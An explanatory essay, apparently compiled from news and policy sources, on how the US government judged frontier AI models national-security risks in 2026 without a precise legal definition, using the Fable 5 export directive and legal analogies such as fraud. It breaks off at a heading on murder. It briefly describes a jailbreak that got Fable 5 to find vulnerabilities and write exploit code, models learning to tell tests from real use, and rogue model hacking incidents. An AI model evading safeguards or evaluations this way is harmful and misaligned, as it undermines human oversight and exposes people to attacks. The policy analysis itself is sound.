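# How a government can judge that an AI model is a serious risk to national security without a precise definition

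## What must be determined, and why is there no exact definition?

A national-security judgement about an AI model is a government's decision that the model is dangerous enough for it to step in. The United States made several in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two models by the developer Anthropic away from the public, and officials asked its rival OpenAI to limit the launch of another model before clearing it for wide release, as the think tank Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No law or technical standard defined exactly when a model becomes dangerous enough for such steps.

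The models at issue are *frontier models*, general-purpose systems whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. Suppose a developer wants to release one, and a government agency has a few weeks to examine it. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would do this work. In the United States, it might be done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. After the examination, the agency knows how many flaws the model found in test software and how often it refused a dangerous request. An official must then decide whether the model is a "serious risk to national security", as the law puts it, but has nothing that connects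 that phrase to the test results.

### The four parts of a determination

A *determination* is an official finding that a model meets a legal threshold, from which some consequence follows. It has four parts:

- The trigger is what must be true, of the model or of the world around it.
- The proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that it is true. Lawyers call this the *standard of proof*.
- The decision-maker is the official or body whose finding counts.
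- The response is what the government may do next. At the mild end it asks for early access to the model; at the other end it orders a recall.

People who complain that "there is no definition" may mean a gap in any of the first three, and the remedies differ. Two bills from the summer of 2026 show the difference. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That settles who decides and what they can do. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), a news report on Lieu's site, describes the targets as models that the government finds to pose "an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security". On that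 description, the trigger is unsettled, because the Secretary would have to work out what "unacceptable" means.

The FRONTIER Act defines its trigger in much more detail. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable, material risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways: it gives help that is not otherwise publicly available with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction, it commits a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't say how probable the harm must be for the risk to be "material", so a government must still judge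 whether a one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths is required or one in ten thousand is enough.

It can also be unclear who the decision-maker is. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, announced that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The same day it joined the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not at first reconcile the two statements, according to its report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Both may well be true, because a weakness can be serious for a system that has to keep secrets for decades without putting ordinary web traffic at immediate risk. But neither statement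 identified the affected systems, and an outsider looking for the government's judgment would first have to know whose judgment counted.

The NSA then told operators of national-security systems to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still urged businesses to move quickly. So people who disagreed about the label largely agreed about the response. This case was easy because better encryption is worth having even if the alarm proves false, whereas a company forced to withdraw its main product over a false alarm gets nothing in return.

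### From capability to harm

Capability, risk and harm are easy to confuse. Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in the software that runs hospital networks. That is a *capability*, and a laboratory can demonstrate it with a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do. The *risk* is the chance that somebody uses the model to attack a hospital that has not repaired the flaw, weighted by how bad the result would be. The *harm* would be the operations cancelled because of the attack. An examiner with a few weeks and a computer can observe the capability but has to infer the risk and the harm.

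Officials worry mostly about four ways that an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and cyberattack is the best documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes a competition involving an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer with little supervision. The agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities (mistakes that let an outsider in) in real software. The report also found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and models have since improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that his company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, proved that AI models are tools of "national strategic consequence". Amodei has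 an interest in his product seeming powerful, but the government evidently thought it was. The Center for American Progress traces the White House's June 2026 order on frontier models to that announcement.

Help with biological or chemical weapons is harder to assess, because so much of the information is already on the internet. An assessment has to measure *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Early uplift studies compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. They found small effects or none, but the groups were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A later study, using models that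 lacked the usual safeguards, found substantial uplift, though its participants worked on harmless stand-in tasks because a realistic experiment might break the law or a weapons treaty. Several developers nonetheless added protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice, which is a very low standard of proof.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That judgment soon looked dated, as later that year the Center for American Progress could point to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". A model that hacks a system on its own initiative is still some way from one that nobody can switch off, and an official would have to judge, among other things, how large that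 gap is.

The remaining way a model can threaten national security is through theft, or use by a hostile state. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *parameters* or *weights*. A foreign intelligence service that copied the file would have the model without the developer's monitoring. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must therefore stop treating security at the leading laboratories as a private business decision. CBS News noted in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the laboratories' discoveries are also worth stealing, including any new method of breaking codes. Government review can add to this danger, because federal systems holding sensitive model details could become a target themselves, as analysts at the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced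 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Some other dangers might belong on the list. Amodei would add automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Bengio and colleagues also cover job losses, but the phrase "national security" doesn't settle whether mass unemployment counts.

### Why a definition is hard to write

Legal norms are broadly either rules or standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a *rule* before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. A court or an official works out the content of a *standard* case by case, as with a duty to drive with reasonable care. (The word has a different sense in "standard of proof".) Someone who drives at 58 in thick fog is within the speed limit but isn't driving with reasonable care. "Serious risk to national security" is a standard. To turn it into a rule, someone would have to specify in advance which features make a model dangerous.

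An exact definition is hard to write partly because attackers and defenders want the same features. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is useful both to the engineer who repairs it and to the thief who exploits it, so a test of that skill cannot separate the two uses. The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for special review of models with advanced cyber abilities, but it also directs agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to such models where appropriate. The same problem arises in biology, where researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and got it to produce more toxic ones. A definition based on capability alone would include much medical and security work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad limits in the cyber field could weaken national security.

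Much of the danger also depends on how a model is released and protected. *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer uses to prevent misuse. A model that only vetted security firms can use, under monitoring, is less dangerous than the same model when everyone can use it, but how much less depends on whether the safeguards work. Researchers have got past filters with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks such as claiming a legitimate purpose or asking about lesser-known chemical weapons. Safeguards offer little protection for an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the parameters, because anyone can copy the file, remove the safeguards and run the model offline, and nobody can recall the copies.

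The threat from a model also depends on society's defences and on who has access to the model. The same model is a smaller threat once hospitals have repaired their software, or once companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. It becomes a larger threat as access spreads. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, The Paypers' summary of the December statement on encryption, reports that the agencies expect AI capabilities to reach cybercriminals and American adversaries. A definition based only on the model would leave out these factors, while one that included them would need revision every time the defences changed.

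"Frontier" does not provide a fixed standard, because it shifts with every release. The Center for American Progress calls it "a moving relative benchmark". A model can drop from the frontier to the middle of the field within a year and still be just as capable of damaging an unprotected water system. What a model can do may also change after release. Outside groups have reportedly drawn more hacking ability out of some models than the pre-release tests had shown, by building better software around them.

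The lack of an exact definition is also partly a matter of timing. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Amodei now thinks it is time for binding regulation, but his proposal uses a number, the computing power that went into a model, only to decide which models need testing. The power to block a release would depend on whether the model poses "unacceptable risks", which is a standard rather than an exact definition, even though Amodei, as a developer, has good reason to want predictable law.

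Even if officials settled on an exact line, they would have to decide whether to publish it. If they do, a developer can tune a model to score just under the line without making it any safer. The tests are already fragile because models have become better at telling a test from real use. If officials keep the line secret, developers can't use it to guide their work. The American government chose secrecy. Under the June order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as *covered frontier models*. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that this is a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the wider testing framework was also still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner could not tell which models the framework covered (*The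 Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Koopman's complaint is a little too strong, at least about what developers can find out. The order lets developers ask whether a model they are building would qualify, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". But by the time a developer gets an answer, it has already spent most of the money on that model, and the answer gives it little help in planning the next one.

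## How has the US government made this judgement in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human guidance. The company did not release it to the public, but gave access to 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected. Its reasons included national security and a concern that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason is a customer's concern about supply, unrelated to whether the model is dangerous. An objection is about the mildest response a government has, and it doesn't require a specific finding.

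The White House had no testing system in place. In January 2025 Trump had rescinded the previous administration's AI order, ending a scheme in which the Commerce Department collected developers' safety-test results, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. After Mythos, officials began to rebuild a testing system. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that they considered having the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local government used. A day after that report, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had wanted innovation without guardrails.

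### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows the government 30 days to review a model. Trump rejected an earlier draft that would have allowed 90 days because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for reviewing the strongest models. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but doesn't need their agreement.

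A developer whose model qualifies can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer can work with officials to choose these partners. Section 3 sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it, although the Brennan Center describes the 30 days as the limit on testing before a broad release.

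The order names a decision-maker but leaves most of the rest open or secret. The threshold is secret and concerns only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not count. The order does not specify how sure the NSA director must be. A developer whose model passes the threshold receives an invitation, but the order has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find. On the Brennan Center's reading, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial trouble.

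Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer only stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on section 3. It doesn't take away their existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer who thought the review had become compulsory could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers under other laws.

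### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block its use in cyberattacks. Before the launch the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had also approved the deployment. If so, the government changed its mind within three days, but the claim comes from a single unnamed source on Anthropic's side.

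At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect at once and ran "until further notice".

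On paper, the order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody that night. Just Security's essay notes that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the shutdown also took a defensive tool away from them.

The government didn't publish the letter. As another Just Security article pointed out soon afterwards, it had published neither the reason for the order nor its legal basis. The text came out through the press, and reporters who saw it described it differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Freifeld wrote that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both descriptions are fair. A risk of that kind is what the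 export regulation requires before the department can send such a notice, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. By repeating the formula, Lutnick identified his legal trigger without giving any fact to show that it had been met. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to an essay on the journal's blog, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

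Everything else about the reason comes from Anthropic or from unnamed sources. On 12 June the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and it complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of one. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to Just Security. Amazon was well informed, since it was working with Anthropic on defensive security and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

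### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, though it didn't deny that the bypass worked. On 12 June it described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In tests it had run by the end of the month, three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot) found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

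This is an argument about uplift. Taking one product off the market protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from half a dozen others. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, Freifeld reported. Anthropic also said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow way around it.

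The argument is good but limited, because the company ran the tests itself and covered only the examples in Amazon's report. The tests could not show what a more determined user would have got from the same technique. Anthropic had also said at the launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. An official might have reasoned that if a narrow bypass had reached the government within three days, a broad one would soon follow, and that it was safer to withdraw the model before then. That would have been a respectable reason for acting on thin proof, but Lutnick didn't give it in his letter.

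He also seems to have decided without much formal advice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The NSA director's classified test could not have informed the decision, because the officials responsible for it had barely started their 60 days, and the Commerce Department had only a consultative role in that process. Within a fortnight, the administration had given one official the job of judging which models were powerful enough to need special care, and another had taken two models away from the public on his own evidence. Members of Congress asked the department for its factual basis and technical evaluation in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), dated 18 June.

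The lack of stated reasons mattered more because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that the Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that a federal judge found this to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration have denied that the dispute had anything to do with the June directive, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. If the government had published a technical finding, outsiders could have checked the denial.

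### How access returned

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after the directive. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. This one contained something like a finding. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what that meant.

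The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote in a post that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The main change Anthropic has described is a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. The company says the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, but if it is accurate, it counts against the directive, because the government's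 own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the recall.

The remedy also doesn't match the stated danger very well. Lutnick had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, yet Fable 5 became available again to foreigners everywhere, and Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreign nationals. It seems more likely that the jailbreak was the real trigger and that export law was the quickest tool available. An American criminal using the same jailbreak would have been just as dangerous, and if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, an export control would not have stopped him. A less likely explanation is that officials thought a foreign spy would gain little from the model once it had better safeguards.

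As access returned, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these promises extended work the company was already doing. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on at least the first of these. Anthropic also complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and the events of June suggest it was right.

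### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to approved organisations, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to the public. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and what the models could do, and the government had asked for a limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

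This case offers even less to examine than Anthropic's. In the statements the Center quotes, OpenAI and Altman do not identify an official, a worrying capability or a test result, or explain what the government learned in the 12 days before it cleared the model. It is also unclear whether the government approved the first users or was only told who they were. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Axios described them as "approved customers".

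The request was much gentler than the directive. OpenAI could keep its chosen partners and didn't have to withdraw a product that people were already using. Asking for a staged launch is a sensible way for officials to get a little more time to look at a model, and if the request is a mistake, the developer loses days of sales rather than having to recall a product. But a request produces no formal decision, so nobody has to write down a reason and a court has no order to review.

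### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been finished on time, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework with the industry. Three sources then confirmed that there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at the review, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, leaving outsiders with less information,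 according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers may volunteer *closed* models, whose parameters they keep private, for government review on agreed security terms. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. The Center for American Progress equates the covered models with frontier models in general. Together with the June order's security threshold, these accounts suggest that the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national-security risks. This is a reconstruction from secondhand reports, and it doesn't show how large a risk has to be for a model to be covered.

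A practical reason for leaving out open models is that many of the best ones are Chinese, and Chinese laboratories will not volunteer their work for US government inspection. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these models. Officials have considered other tools, including trade blacklisting and an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

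But the exclusion fits badly with the reasoning behind the June directive. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is open. If officials worry about what a model can do, reviewing only closed American models will leave some of the same abilities available to anyone. This matters less while open models trail the best closed ones, but Axios reported at the end of June that China was moving closer to its own competitor to Mythos.

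In October Conner was still asking who had access to the framework and whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The second question is pressing for Britain because UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch. A rule against sharing would remove one of the few outside checks on an American assessment.

### Is the system voluntary?

The administration says it doesn't license AI models. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and White House officials still called the framework voluntary when they finished it in August. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps nevertheless add up to a "de facto licensing system", in which the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may have a model. The Center sees a "stark contradiction" between the order's disclaimer and the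 directive that followed ten days later.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's action did not strictly contradict the disclaimer, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and he relied on export law. A developer could still reasonably have concluded that the promise offered little protection. For 18 days Anthropic was literally subject to a licensing requirement, and it had a letter with instructions for applying. When access returned, Lutnick said his office had worked to "approve" the product.

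The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. The Center is certain that the company took note of what happened to Anthropic before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the two events being two weeks apart. OpenAI described its decision as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and a company might well accept a short delay to keep a good relationship with officials it deals with every week. In that case, the request would have been voluntary in the ordinary sense. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, because a company would put out much the same statement whether it complied out of fear or goodwill.

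Critics of the June directive come from both sides of politics. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as an escalation in the "politicization of AI", though he also thought Anthropic had invited it by pressing for far-reaching controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Most of these critics dispute how the government decided, but do not rule out holding back some models.

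The June order's tests are voluntary in that there is no penalty for refusing one, but the word is misleading if it suggests that a developer can safely refuse. Calling the arrangement "licensing" would, if anything, overstate the protections developers have. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons, and appeal. A developer of a frontier model faces a classified threshold and an unpublished framework, a combination that The Next Web called a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. The developer also has no assurance that the government won't intervene after a model passes the test, since Fable 5 had already been through government testing when Lutnick's letter arrived.

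### The autumn

In late September several leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Its commitments are voluntary, but Trump called its principles "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

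The task force seems to have less power than its name suggests. It is to coordinate agencies and report to Trump within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. The report is to cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Nothing in the reported charter lets the task force hold back a model. It does include more people than Lutnick consulted in June, among them Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who is a vice chair.

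Clayton has focused on what happens after something goes wrong. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he argues that developers are responsible when their systems break into other people's websites. The task force is considering whether to make developers report such incidents. He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted through a State Department website during tests. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems.

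A trigger of this kind is much easier to apply than a judgement about a model's potential. An official can check whether the agents submitted the applications, and doesn't have to forecast anything before asking the developer to report the incident and help with repairs. But the trigger only applies after an incident has happened. That is tolerable for unwanted visa forms but not for an attack on a power grid, so even with a duty to report incidents, the government would still need a way to judge dangerous models before their release.

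By December the administration was working mainly through the accord. On 3 December members of its AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January. The White House said that officials and companies at the meeting had "reiterated the government's assessment", published the day before, that the AI industry's discoveries about encryption were not an emergency.

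## Is a vague legal threshold a reason not to act?

American officials held back AI models in 2026 without an exact account of what makes a model dangerous. One natural response is that they should have waited until they had one, because a government that can't describe what it is looking for has no business ordering anyone to stop. But courts send people to prison under laws whose central terms nobody has managed to define exactly either. That fact is the basis of an argument for acting:

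1. The law already governs very grave matters, including fraud and murder, through terms that nobody can define exactly.
2. It does so tolerably well. Most cases are easy, and courts settle most of the hard ones without the law breaking down.
3. If a legal term can do its work without an exact definition, the lack of one is not by itself a reason to leave a danger ungoverned.
4. So the lack of an exact definition of a dangerous model is not by itself a reason to leave such models ungoverned.

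If the argument's premises are true, a government can't use the missing definition as its only excuse for doing nothing. But the argument doesn't show that AI models are dangerous enough to need governing, that officials would govern them well, or that any particular model has crossed a line. Whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick was right to restrict Fable 5 depends on facts about that model, which a comparison with fraud can't supply. It also doesn't show that every vague phrase is good enough, since some vague laws work much better than others.

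In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024) asked how a government might ban research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems more capable in general than humanity, and raised a comparison with murder. A killing is murder only if the killer had certain intentions and beliefs, which courts judge all the time even though nobody can observe them directly. tsvibt, who claims to know "roughly nothing about policy", offered the comparison more as a question than a proof, and still thought AGI was hard to define.

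Apolitical's *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that debates about what counts as AI probably can't be resolved, but that they needn't hold up legislators, because the purpose of regulation is to protect people from harm. That purpose doesn't entirely remove the need for a definition, though. An inspector trying to prevent harm still needs at least a rough description of a dangerous product to decide which products to inspect.

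### Why lawmakers leave terms open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of vague terms in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. A family car is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether a bicycle or a child's electric toy car is one, and no dictionary will settle it. Hart thought general terms in law have a clear core and a doubtful edge. Lawmakers can't foresee everything people will bring to the park. They also haven't fully decided what they want until a case forces them to weigh children's fun against the peace of other visitors.

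"Serious risk to national security" also has clear cases. If anyone could download a model that would take over a power grid's controls on a simple request, few officials would need a definition to call it a serious risk. A model that only sorts family photographs is just as clearly harmless. Fable 5, with its narrow jailbreak, was in between. A critic could fairly worry that almost every model an official has to judge will be in between, because developers don't knowingly offer catastrophic models for release and nobody reviews the harmless ones.

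A vague standard can also cost less than a precise rule. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared their costs. Lawmakers spend more on writing a rule, because they have to investigate and decide everything in advance. A standard takes less work to write, but the people who have to obey or apply it spend more later on legal advice and disputes. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the same situation recurs. Millions of drivers use the roads in much the same way every day, so it makes sense to set a speed limit once. If the conduct is rare and varied, lawmakers who write a detailed rule will spend a lot of effort on questions that never come up.

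Frontier models are few and differ greatly, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But a developer that wrongly guesses how officials will decide loses a great deal. Kaplow also recognised that decisions under a standard can set precedents, after which the standard works more like a rule. The American government got little of this benefit in 2026 because officials published so few of their reasons.

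### Fraud

Under the federal wire fraud statute, anyone who uses electronic communications to carry out a "scheme or artifice to defraud" faces up to 20 years in prison. Congress never defined the phrase, and judges have spent decades deciding what it covers. In 1987 the Supreme Court limited it to schemes aimed at money or property. Congress responded by adding schemes that deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services", an even vaguer phrase. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court limited that phrase to bribes and kickbacks, because a wider reading might have been unconstitutionally vague.

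Two later cases show how fine the legal distinction can be. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a property developer had helped to rig the bidding for contracts in upstate New York. Prosecutors said he had deprived the non-profit that ran the bidding of information it needed to control its own assets. The Court rejected this theory because such information is not a traditional form of property.

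In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of defendants who had won contracts to paint two Philadelphia landmarks. They had promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. Pennsylvania's transport department was satisfied with the painting, and the defendants argued that it had got its money's worth. The Court held that someone who uses a material lie to get another person's money commits fraud even without trying to leave the victim poorer.

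Some of these cases reflect poorly on fraud law. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that the prosecutors in *Ciminelli* might have kept their convictions if they had described the same conduct as a scheme to get the non-profit's money. Just before *Kousisis*, four federal appeals courts allowed a fraud conviction even if the defendant intended no loss, and five did not, so the same lie could be a federal crime in Philadelphia but not in New York.

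The justices also left open what makes a lie "material". A lie may be material if a reasonable person would care about it, or only if it concerns the essence of the bargain. Justice Gorsuch thought the majority's approach would make a babysitter a federal criminal if she lied about her criminal record to get a job, even if she then took excellent care of the children.

All nine justices voted to uphold the convictions in *Kousisis*, even though some questions about what counts as fraud remained open, and none of them proposed to stop punishing fraud until those questions were settled. Most swindlers have done things that are clearly fraud. David Kwok wrote in 2023, in a passage quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud*, that the Court had "steadily narrowed" the reach of the wire fraud statutes over decades. The Court did this by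 adding limits, such as requiring that the lie be material, without ever defining fraud exactly.

The materiality requirement excludes lies that make no difference to the victim's decision. Officials could limit a vague AI threshold in the same way by requiring uplift, which would exclude capabilities that don't help an attacker. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would have been a good first case for this requirement.

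### Murder

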